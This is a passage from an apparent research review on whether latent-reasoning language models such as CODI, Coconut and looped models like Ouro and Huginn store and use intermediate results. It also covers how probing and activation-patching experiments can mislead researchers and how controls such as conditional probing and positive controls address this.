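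In their own control, Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 through the same stages but with fixed filler tokens in place of the latent ones. It reached 24.1 percent accuracy, ten points below Coconut. So feeding states back can help a model that has never practised answering directly, but one that also practises direct answers may learn to do much of the same calculation while it reads the question.

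### Storing and computing

Shen and colleagues noticed that the results they decoded from CODI were separated by seemingly meaningless latent tokens, which they suggested might be placeholders. *Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 workshop paper on CODI, proposes that these tokens have a function, with even-numbered steps storing numbers and odd-numbered steps carrying out the operations. Interfering with the numerical information did the most damage at the storage steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

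Both results fit the account, but the pattern does not seem to be general. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw something similar in the CODI version of GPT-2. In the CODI version of Llama, only some tokens held results, and they did not clearly alternate with the others. The Coconut models did not show the pattern either. In the Carmen example, the results appear in states 1, 4 and 6.

The labels "odd" and "even" also depend on where the count starts. Cywinski and colleagues found intermediate results in the third and fifth latent tokens of a CODI model, while a follow-up post, *Latent reasoning sprint 1: tuned lens and logit lens on CODI*, reports them most often at positions 2 and 4. These are the same positions if the post's numbering starts from zero.

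### Replacing an intermediate result

Cywinski and colleagues used 20 templates for word problems, each with two intermediate results. In one, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24.

The logit lens decoded the third latent token to 8 and the fifth to 16. Across 1,000 prompts, the intermediate results had a high probability at these positions even when the final answer was wrong. The 24 did not appear in any latent token, which makes sense because CODI's training leaves out the last written step.

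The team then replaced latent tokens with averages taken from other prompts. Accuracy did not change if those prompts had the same intermediate result, but it fell notably if they had different results and the replacement was at the third or fifth position. So these two tokens matter mainly because of the number each one holds, and this number can be moved from one problem to another.

In their most specific test, Cywinski and colleagues gave the fifth token a chosen value. Replacing the 16 with a 20, for example, should change the answer from 24 to 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, though still not very often, so the change did more than disrupt the model. They point out that the question itself still favoured the original answer.

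To measure how much the latent tokens contribute alone, the team averaged out the numbers in the question, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent tokens raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent normally. Tokens averaged from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, while tokens from problems with different results did not help. The intermediate results therefore account for nearly everything useful in the latent tokens, but the model also relies heavily on what it computes while processing the question.

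This is the clearest case of a latent reasoning model using a stored arithmetic result, although it comes from one small model solving problems with a fixed structure.

### Longer calculations

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model to multiply a running value by the next number and add 1, modulo 50. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the running value goes from 2 to 7, and the answer is 29.

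In problems of this length, the intermediate value was readable at all six latent tokens. The team changed the second input, which made the intermediate value wrong, and then patched in states from the correct run. Patching the marker that opens latent mode restored every answer, and patching the first latent token restored about 80 percent. Patching any later latent token restored none, although the intermediate value was just as readable there.

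A further test suggests that the model holds several usable copies of the value, so repairing a late copy leaves the earlier wrong ones in place. When the team stopped the answer position from attending to either the latent tokens or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. Restoring access to any one of the first four latent tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The last input instead bypassed the latent tokens and went straight from the question to the answer position, where the model completed the final operation.

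With four or more operations, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. With a prime modulus, accuracy dropped and the readable steps weakened or disappeared. Liang and Pan explain this as Liang and colleagues did for small looped models: a prime modulus lets the model discard much less information about earlier values, and its six tokens seem unable to hold the rest.

### Tests in which latent tokens hardly matter

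In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of about seven to eight billion parameters with Coconut and tested them on MMLU, swapping latent tokens between questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 60.9 percent with latent tokens from the same question and 61.0 percent with those from another. Swapping written steps instead cut its accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. The other three models gave similar results, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that latent tokens are placeholders.

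The evidence does not support that conclusion for arithmetic. The models had learned Coconut on ProntoQA, one of the logic datasets on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent tokens unnecessary, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge. These tasks may never have required the models to store anything useful in their latent tokens. The exchange is still a good test, and Cywinski and colleagues found that a similar exchange lowers accuracy on problems with two intermediate results.

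*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares arithmetic with commonsense reasoning by setting one latent token at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models. In several models, this changed at least 10 to 20 percent of answers on GSM8K, but mostly under 10 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Latent tokens thus matter more for arithmetic, though even there, removing any single one leaves most answers unchanged. Changing a latent token often affected a later token rather than the next one, while written steps mainly affected the step right after them.

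### Steps without latent tokens

In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) separates the effect of training from the effect of feeding hidden states back, because neither model studied has latent tokens. One was Qwen2.5-72B, which Yu told to answer without writing steps. The other was a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model whose developers had gradually removed the written steps during training, the approach that inspired Coconut's training stages.

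A typical problem was E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1. Yu trained probes to read each of the five values from the last token of the prompt at each layer. In the Qwen model, the probes could read the first value and the answer but hardly any of the values in between. In the Mistral model, the values became readable one after another through the layers, with probe accuracy for each value starting to rise once the previous one was readable. With five steps, the model had too few layers to finish the calculation.

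Training on written steps that are removed as training proceeds can therefore be enough to produce readable steps, although Mistral and Qwen also differ in size and design. Readable steps did not make the model better at the task, since Mistral solved 4.8 percent of the five-step problems, compared with 65.2 percent for Qwen.

Yu suspects that Qwen guesses answers from experience, but Qwen might instead add up the given numbers at the end. These problems only add or subtract given numbers, so a model can combine 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 without working out each variable, as Lin and colleagues showed for GPT-2. Qwen might also keep a running total at earlier tokens, where Yu did not look. Reversing the order of the equations cut Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems to 14.9 percent, which fits a running total better than a single sum at the end, because order should matter less for a single sum.

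### A larger model that mixes text and latent tokens

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, presents SWITCH, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes out most of its reasoning but can enter latent mode for short stretches. It solved 79.3 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 80.6 percent for a version that writes out all its reasoning. SWITCH still writes about 1,700 tokens per problem, so the latent tokens replace only a small part of the text.

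Yang and colleagues selected problems that the model had solved using latent tokens, then interfered with those tokens. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 33.3 percent when they set the states to zero, to 81.0 percent when they skipped the latent tokens, and to 90.5 percent when they replaced the states with random vectors of the same length. They conclude that the latent tokens perform a calculation specific to the problem.

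The result for random vectors makes that doubtful. A random vector contains no information about the problem, so if the model needed an intermediate result from that state, random replacement should do at least as much harm as skipping the state. It did less. A zero vector is unlike anything in the model's training and may derail the text that follows, which is also a problem for the zeroing test in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. The percentages would also fit a set of only 21 problems, with 7, 17 and 19 correct. If the set is that small, skipping and random replacement differ by two problems.

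Yang and colleagues also found that at every latent token, the model gave a probability of nearly 1 to leaving latent mode. It stayed in that mode solely because the developers required a minimum number of tokens. Only the first latent token also decoded to words related to the problem, such as "inverse" and "angle" for a trigonometry question. The team infers that the useful computation happens in this first transition, which would mean that feeding states back several times in a row contributes very little in this model.

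### What carries over to looped models

If training on written steps makes latent steps readable, it should do so in looped models too. LOTUS, which trains its latent blocks to decode to the written steps, fits this prediction. But looped models can also develop readable steps without such training. Liang and colleagues found readable, usable steps in small looped models trained only on final answers. Some of those models also handled a prime modulus well and had clearer steps with it, the opposite of what Liang and Pan found in CODI. We therefore can't predict how readable Huginn's steps are from how readable CODI's are.

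The two kinds of model also store intermediate results differently. A latent token remains in the sequence, so CODI can store an 8 in the third token and attend to it several steps later. A looped model updates the state at the same token on every pass, so an 8 from the third iteration is lost unless the state carries it forward or another token has copied it. The finding that the third latent token holds the first result therefore has no direct equivalent for the iterations of a looped model.

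The replacement method of Cywinski and colleagues can be applied to Huginn. Researchers could average Huginn's states at a given token and iteration over many problems whose intermediate result is 8, insert the average into a problem whose intermediate result is 7, and check whether the answer changes to the one that 8 would give. As with the other interventions proposed for Huginn, they would probably have to repeat the replacement on every later pass.

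It is easier to test whether extra latent computation helps in looped models, because Huginn and Ouro can run the same weights for fewer iterations and were trained with varying numbers of them. Testing whether latent tokens help required training new models that could also answer directly. Ouro's accuracy on direct answers, for example, rises between one loop and four, and this rise can't come from a difference in training data.

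## What does a successful or failed probe show?

Suppose a hidden state stores two numbers from a question, a = 7 and b = 5, and nothing else. A linear probe multiplies each stored number by a weight and adds the results. With both weights set to 1, it outputs 12, and it gets every other sum right too. A researcher who trained this probe to predict the sum would report perfect accuracy, even though the probe, not the model, did the addition.

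A linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 would read the difference, 2, from the same state equally well, so the state is no better evidence of addition than of subtraction. But no linear probe can read the last digit of the sum from these two numbers, because that digit drops from 9 to 0 when the sum reaches 10. A probe with its own hidden layer could learn to read it.

Looped models are especially vulnerable to this problem. Huginn's loop receives the input again on every pass, and both Huginn and Ouro can attend back to the question's tokens, so copies of the inputs are always available.

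### How much can a probe learn by itself?

One remedy is to measure what a probe can learn on its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo's hidden states to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "the" might always be labelled a verb. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

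| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's LSTM layers with an untrained LSTM, the linear probe still reached 96.3 percent, so high accuracy did not require those layers to be trained.

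*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this control because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, which makes the task trivial and unlike language. According to Belinkov, the same researchers argue for using the most powerful probe available, since a weak one underestimates the information in a state. But by that standard, a state that preserves the whole question contains the answer, whether or not the model has calculated anything. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares this to an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the readable version but is far less useful.

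*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of thought will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore uses a control task that shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control. A study of a looped model could shuffle labels among states at the same iteration.

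However, measuring selectivity would not reveal that the probe itself computed 7 + 5. With only two weights, the probe could hardly memorise random labels, so it would count as highly selective.

### Giving the probe the inputs

Conditional probing does address that case. Hewitt and colleagues train two probes, one on the hidden state h together with some baseline information B, and one on B alone. The score is the difference in performance:

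Perf([B, h]) − Perf([B, 0]).

In the opening example, B is the numbers 7 and 5. The probe on B alone outputs 12, so the hidden state adds nothing and its score is zero. If the state also held the last digit of the sum, a linear probe would predict that digit better from B and the state than from B alone, and the score would be positive.

Subtracting the score of a probe on B from that of a probe on h would not work as well. A state might record only what a word leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in this sentence. That state would predict parts of speech worse than the word does, although it contains information the word lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in ELMo. Subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent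 loss between layers was information that the word already provided.

A probe may also read something correlated with its target. Klein (2026) gives a simple example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second outputs 1 or 1.5 when the review praises the service and 0 or 0.5 when it doesn't, so it separates the two kinds of review perfectly, even though its output also depends on the food.

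Klein found real probes that behave this way. In the training data, opinions of food and service agreed in 90 percent of reviews. In probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between its scores for bad and good service. Balanced training data made the probes much less sensitive to opinions of the food.

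Arithmetic problems have similar correlations. If the answer is a + b − c and c is small, the intermediate value a + b is close to the answer. A probe trained to read the intermediate value may instead be reading the answer, unless the researcher chooses problems in which the two are less correlated.

### Readable but not needed

Even when a probe detects the right property, the model may not use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one LSTM trained on this version predicted tense with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent when the LSTM was trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

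Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, which was still above the 50 percent expected from guessing and nearly the same for both versions. In an artificial task, networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into half the strings at random, and a probe could tell which strings contained it, although the c was irrelevant to the task.

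To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove that property from its hidden states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT's final hidden states in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94 percent. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

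| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries quite well, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not predict the damage from removal. The phrase-boundary result, however, applies only to the final states. When BERT predicted masked words, removing phrase boundaries from its middle layers lowered its accuracy somewhat. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find.

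The size of the damage depends on how precisely researchers remove a property. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, the original method did less damage than its random control, so the damage was not evidence that BERT used those properties. Removing parts of speech with the original method lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 73.0 percent. Two newer methods, which delete far fewer directions, lowered it only to 86.9 and 90.2 percent. BERT seems to use parts of speech at this stage, but less than the original method indicated.

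A model may also recover information that researchers remove. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it, and probes on those layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The loops of Huginn and Ouro would probably also recover information after a single deletion.

### The case for probing

Defenders of probing accept most of this criticism but argue that knowing what can be read from a model's representations, and where, narrows the hypotheses worth testing. Belinkov concludes that better controls support relative claims, for example that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Such findings have had practical uses. Probes helped show that lower layers of language models handle local patterns, which led another team to build a question-answering model whose lower layers process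 the question and the passage separately.

Jin and Rinard (2024) argue in *Latent Causal Probing* that probing supports strong conclusions when researchers know exactly how the data were generated, as in their simulated grid world. The invented entities and relations used to train small looped models come close to meeting this condition, but ordinary word problems do not.

Probes are also useful because they could help researchers choose which hidden states to patch first. For a 50-token question, a Huginn run with 32 iterations and four layers in the block produces 50 × 32 × 4 = 6,400 hidden states inside the loop. Patching each of them separately across many questions would take a lot of computation.

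Negative probe results are reliable only if probes rarely miss information that the model uses. Elazar and colleagues assume that a model cannot use information that a probe cannot read better than chance. Ravichander and colleagues likewise suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. But there is now good evidence against relying on negative results.

### A copied digit that ordinary probes miss

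A digit copied from the question is the simplest value a probe could look for. Merin tested this case with 137 families of word problems, based on 77 problems. Each family had ten versions that differed only in the last digit of one number. Merin ran them through two looped models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, and two standard ones, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

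In one test, Merin subtracted the average state of each family before training the probe. To see why this helps, suppose the state is a single number. One problem sets it to 40 and another to 40.5, and the copied digit then adds a tenth of its value. A state of 40.8 could mean an 8 in the first problem or a 3 in the second. An ordinary probe receives only the 40.8, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Subtracting the family average removes the problem's contribution and leaves only the digit's effect.

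The table shows how often each probe read the digit correctly. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The first two rows give the range over the loops or layers tested. The last two give the best result for ordinary probes trained on many more problems.

| | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family average subtracted | 92–97% | 72–92% | 75–98% | 58–99% |
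| Ordinary probe | 15–23% | 14–17% | 12–14% | 13–27% |
| Ordinary, 5,249 training questions | 36% | 22% | 19% | 43% |
| Ordinary, 45,249 training questions | – | 31% | – | 52% |

The probe that used family averages was tested on problems that were not in its training data. It could predict the digit in them only because the models represent the digit similarly across problems. An ordinary probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the models represent the digit differently in each problem.

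The 52 percent comes from Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, and no other layer Merin tested in that model exceeded 29 percent. More training data helped but did not close the gap. The last doubling of the data added less than one percentage point on the main test questions. It added slightly more on questions from the same source as most of the extra training data, so a larger and better-matched set might still improve the result.

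The digit is hard to read because it changes the state very little. In Ouro-1.4B, the states for the ten versions of a problem differed only 5 to 7 percent as much as the states for different problems. Merin also replaced the digit with random words in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The words affected directions with about as much other variation as those the digit affected, but they changed the state more, and an ordinary probe identified them 24 to 74 percent of the time.

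This result has two limits. Subtracting the family average requires the other versions of the same problem, so the method can show that a digit is present but can't read it from a single new prompt. The gap also depends on variation in the wording. For bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe read digits from both numbers at the last token with 96 to 100 percent accuracy, because those prompts differ only in their numbers.

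### Irrelevant words leave traces too

Merin then added an unrelated sentence to the problem, such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches." In Ouro-1.4B, a probe with the family average subtracted identified the last digit of the number in that sentence 96 to 100 percent of the time. When the sentence gave the benches a colour, such as "red", the probe identified the colour 99 to 100 percent of the time.

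A probe trained to read the numbers a problem needed could also read an irrelevant number in it, with 78 to 97 percent accuracy, so Ouro seems to copy both kinds of number in much the same form. Changing the irrelevant number almost never changed the first token of the model's answer. The copy of that number is therefore unlikely to be part of a calculation.

This makes the opening example realistic. If every input leaves a copy at the last token, a probe for a sum may compute it from the copies of the two numbers. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the model computed the value, and a failed one is weak evidence that the value is absent. Neither result shows whether the model uses the value. Merin could read the country, for example, but it had no effect on the answer.

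### What this means for claims about looped models

A failed probe is least informative on varied word problems such as those in GSM8K, where even copied digits are hard to read. It is more informative on uniform questions like the bracketed sums that Lu and colleagues gave Huginn. They used lenses, so their negative result doesn't show what a trained probe would find. Computed values may also be easier to read than copied ones. In small transformers trained on problems without varied wording, Merin found no comparable gap for a computed value, but nobody has tested this in a full language model.

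Positive results need a baseline that includes the inputs. Lam-Muir used an untrained copy of the model for comparison, which controls for inputs that even an untrained network passes on in readable form. But training could make the starting entity and the relations easier to read even if the model hasn't followed any links. A probe could then use them to guess the answer, since some combinations may make certain answers more likely. Giving the probe the entity and relations directly, as in conditional probing, would be a stricter test.

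Changes in a probe's accuracy from one loop to the next can also mislead. In Ouro-2.6B, Merin's probe read the copied digit with 92 percent accuracy in the first loop but only 72 to 78 percent in later ones, although the digit in the question stayed the same. If a copied input can become harder to read, a fall in accuracy does not show that the model has stopped using a value. Nor does a rise show that the model has just computed one, because the loop may only have made existing information easier to read. The improvement that Blayney and colleagues found over Huginn's first ten or so iterations is ambiguous for the same reason.

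Probes for sentence structure can also compute part of the answer themselves. Of the openings "The toy of the boys", "The toys of the boys", "The toy that the boys" and "The toys that the boys", only the first requires the next verb to be singular. Suppose the model's state at "boys" holds a 1 if the first noun is singular and another 1 if the word after that noun is "of". Their sum is 2 only for the first opening, so a linear probe could predict the verb's number perfectly from these two copies, even if the model never worked out which noun is the subject. Conditional probing could not show that the model had added anything, because the copies alone would give 100 percent accuracy. Researchers would need a larger set of sentences, in which a linear probe on the individual words could not perfectly predict the verb's number.

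## Can a computed value be told apart from copied inputs, and is it used?

Maya has 30 stickers, a friend gives her 30 more, and she then uses 13 on a card. A model that answers 47 may have computed 60 as an intermediate step, or it may have got 47 another way. Reading 60 with a probe does not show which happened, because copies of both 30s reach the position where the answer begins, and the probe can add them itself.

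Merin designed a five-step protocol for this problem and applied it to Ouro-1.4B, using thousands of stories whose answer is a + b − c. The model never writes the intermediate value, a + b.

1. Check whether a probe reads a + b better than copies of the inputs would allow.
2. Change the story so that it requires a − b, and check whether the signal changes too.
3. Compare the signal with artificial hidden states that mix the inputs without computing a + b.
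4. Rank a + b against other combinations of the inputs.
5. Replace the part of the state that encodes a + b, and check whether the answer changes.

A value counts as computed if it passes steps 1 to 3, and as used if it also passes step 5. Step 4 is only descriptive.

Ouro writes an answer one digit at a time. Merin supplied the correct tens digit, the 4 in 47, and examined the hidden state at that token, from which Ouro predicts the 7. All the tests concern the last digits of the numbers.

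### More than copies

A linear probe cannot reliably read the last digit of a + b from separate copies of a and b. Merin measured the accuracy of such a probe when given the input digits instead of a hidden state, and called it the copy ceiling. Comparing a hidden-state probe with this ceiling is conditional probing with the inputs as the baseline. If the hidden-state probe is more accurate, the state must contain some mixture of the inputs.

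In two studies of 7,200 problems each, the probe for a + b beat its ceiling by 21 and 22 percentage points after the last loop. It did not beat the ceiling at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins.

However, a mixture of a and b is not necessarily their sum. Merin also gave Ouro bare questions of the form "What is A plus B?" At the last token of the prompt, the probe beat the ceiling by 37 points for a + b and by 46 points for a − b, although answering the question does not require the difference.

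The word problems were less ambiguous, since the probe read a + b better than a − b in all 24 story templates. But in the first study, a + b led the best rival combination by 12 points, short of the 15-point threshold Merin had set beforehand. In the second study it led by 7.5 points and passed only because Merin had lowered the threshold to 2.5 after the first result.

### From giving to taking

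For a third study, Merin wrote 12 new stories in two versions. In one, a friend "gave her B more stickers", so the answer is a + b − c. In the other, the friend "took B of her stickers", so it is a − b − c. Ouro correctly answered 67 percent of the giving problems and 77 percent of the taking problems.

If Ouro computes the first step, the signal should change from encoding a + b in one version to encoding a − b in the other. It should stay the same if it came from a general blend of the inputs or a fixed tendency to encode sums.

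To compare them, Merin removed from the hidden states everything that copies of a, b, c and the answer's last digit could explain. The table shows how much of the remaining variance each combination accounts for. Merin used remainders after division by 5 instead of last digits because a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd, so the last digit of one partly reveals the other's.

| Story | a + b | a − b |
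|---|---|---|
| Giving (requires a + b) | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Taking (requires a − b) | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The required combination leads by 0.2 points in the giving stories and by 0.7 in the taking stories, an average of 0.45. A fixed preference for sums or differences would raise one lead and lower the other by the same amount, so it would not affect this average. Merin divides the average lead by the average share of the required combination, (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. The ratio is 0.63 when calculated from unrounded figures.

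Merin built 420 sets of artificial hidden states to find out what ratio mixing alone could produce. These states contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, such as products of random codes or the output of a random network, but no term for a + b or a − b. The highest ratio among them was 0.19. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to set a threshold of 0.30, and Ouro's signal is well above it.

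The tens digit is a possible confound. It depends on whether the last digits produce a carry or a borrow, which depends on the operation, so a state that only reflects the tens digit would also seem to follow the story. When Merin removed the carry and borrow as well, the ratio was 0.57, above the threshold of 0.25 from new artificial states matched to this study. But the lead in the giving stories shrank to 0.1 points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. So the signal follows the operation, but narrowly, and it makes up less than 1 percent of the remaining variance.

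Merin compared a + b with 30 other combinations of the inputs in the first two studies. The sum a + b ranked first in the second study but narrowly behind a − c in the first. The high rank of a − c is not simply noise, because one can also solve the problem by computing a − c and then adding b. By the rule Merin had fixed in advance, the result weakened the claim that Ouro holds a + b itself.

A more basic problem is that no probe can tell whether Ouro added a and b first or combined the finished answer with a copy of c. The answer is a + b − c, so adding c back gives a + b (47 + 13 = 60 in the sticker problem), and the state would contain exactly the same value in both cases. Changing the story does not help, because in the taking version the answer plus c is a − b. Removing the answer and c separately does not help either, because it leaves any combination of the two in place.

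Merin checked whether a + b appears earlier in training than the answer, as it might if small models first learned to form that value and then used it to find the answer. In 18 small transformers trained from scratch, a signal that tracked the operation never appeared before the answer did.

### The first operation test failed

Before comparing variance shares, Merin compared how accurately probes could read a + b and a − b, and Ouro passed that test too. Merin then tried the accuracy test on a case where the answer is known. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, solved two-step problems by writing the intermediate value and then the answer, as in "b = 5, a = 6". One token before the model writes the 5, its state must contain that value. The test did not detect it, because the required combination led by 1.7 points and the test required a lead of 5.

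The reason was that probes at that token could decode even random functions of the two operands with 99 to 100 percent accuracy. Both a + b and a − b therefore scored near the maximum, and neither could lead by much. Variance shares do not have this ceiling, because a combination that the model encodes strongly accounts for more of the state's variance than one that a probe can only reconstruct from the operands.

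Merin fixed the details of the new test before trying it on fresh cases. The test detected the value in Qwen2.5-7B (ratio 0.65) and Mistral-7B (0.48) just before each model wrote it, and gave no false positives in 420 new sets of artificial states. Merin had replaced a smaller Qwen model with Mistral after seeing that the smaller model answered too few problems correctly to count, but did not change the test.

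### How replacing part of a state can mislead

Researchers can test whether a model uses a value by replacing only the part of the hidden state that lies along the directions encoding it, which together form a subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this replacement can change the output even when the model does not normally use those directions.

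Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit holds the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third unit does the copying.

An input of 3 gives hidden units of (3, 0, 3). A patch then brings in the value from an input of 5 along a direction that weights the first two units equally. The two inputs differ by 2 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds 1 to each, giving (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the stored input, although the third unit has not changed.

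Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands something to the other person, whose name is the correct answer. They searched one feed-forward layer for a direction that encodes the order of the names, and patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. Most of the effect also vanished when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. But in the model's main hidden state, they got similar results from patching one direction, only the part of it that can influence the output, or the whole state, so the model probably uses that direction.

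Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues note that in the three-unit network the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates, because a suitable rotation turns the suspicious direction into the one that carries the input. Whichever definition is right, it is worth checking whether patching the whole state has the same effect as patching part of it.

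In arithmetic, the directions that encode a sum overlap with those that encode its inputs, so replacing the sum may also replace a copied digit, and this may be why the answer changes. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the directions for an intermediate value changed the value the model then wrote in 30 percent of pairs. When Merin projected out the copied digit's directions, so that the replacement left them unchanged, the rate fell to 2 percent.

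Projecting out too much causes the opposite error, classifying a used value as unused. In one small transformer, replacing the directions for a value changed the answer in 97 percent of pairs. After Merin projected out copies of both inputs, the test classified the same value as unused, because the directions it no longer replaced contained most of the value.

A negative result means little without a positive control, a case in which the model is known to use the value and the test detects it. The control should resemble the case being tested, because a value the model is about to write is much easier to detect than a weakly encoded one it never writes.

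### A country that the model never writes

Merin's clearest control is the capital-city task, in which Qwen2.5-7B has to identify a city's country without writing it. Merin used 1,038 cities in 25 countries, and the model placed every city correctly. Merin then replaced the 24 directions that distinguish the countries with those of another country, and projected out copies of the city's name. The table shows how often the answer changed to the other country's capital.

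| What Merin replaced | At the city's last token | At the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| The country's directions | 79% | 0% |
| The whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

At the prompt's last token, the country was easy to read from layer 12 onward, but replacing the whole state there had no effect at the layers in the table (8 to 16) and almost none up to layer 20. By layer 24 the model had looked up the capital, and replacing the state changed the answer every time. So the model used the country at the city's token and did not use the country at the last token, even though it was equally readable there.

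The replacement test gave the correct result at both tokens, but the country was an easy case. Projecting out the city's name removed only 1 percent of the country's directions, and the model encodes countries far more strongly than Ouro encodes a + b.

To study a calculated value, Merin trained five six-layer transformers from scratch. Given x, z and w, each model had to compute x + z or x − z, convert the result with a fixed scrambled table, and add w, all modulo 23. The scrambling rules out the shortcut of adding everything at the end. The models never wrote the first result, but replacing it inside the model at a semicolon eight tokens before the answer changed the answer in all five, 60 to 98 percentage points more often than a random replacement did. The same replacement had no such effect in five comparison models whose task never required x + z or x − z.

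In these models, the operation test gave a positive result at every token that Merin scored, including filler tokens where the value was readable but replacing it had no effect. A positive result is therefore evidence that a value is present, but not that the model uses it.

Information about nested structure can also be readable but unused. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe could estimate how deeply a bracket was nested (correlation 0.67), but removing the depth information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Activation patching traced the models' method to attention in layer 1.

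### Does Ouro use a + b?

For Ouro, Merin paired giving stories that had the same c but different values of a + b. If Ouro uses the a + b directions, replacing them in one story with those from its partner should change the last digit of the answer to the partner's. Merin tried this once, after loop 3. Because Ouro tends to restore its original content, Merin also tried it at the ends of loops 1, 2 and 3 together. Even replacing the directions for the answer itself changed the written digit in only 0.9 percent of pairs when done just once, at the end of loop 1.

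| Directions replaced | After loop 3 only | After loops 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 90% | 91% |
| a + b | 1.7% | about 4% |
| a − b | 3.2% | about 6% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The sum a + b counts as unused under the rule Merin set in advance, because it changed the answer less often than a − b, a value these stories do not require. But later results from the small transformers showed that this comparison is weak. The directions for the opposite operation changed the answer about as often as the correct ones, even for a value that these models certainly used.

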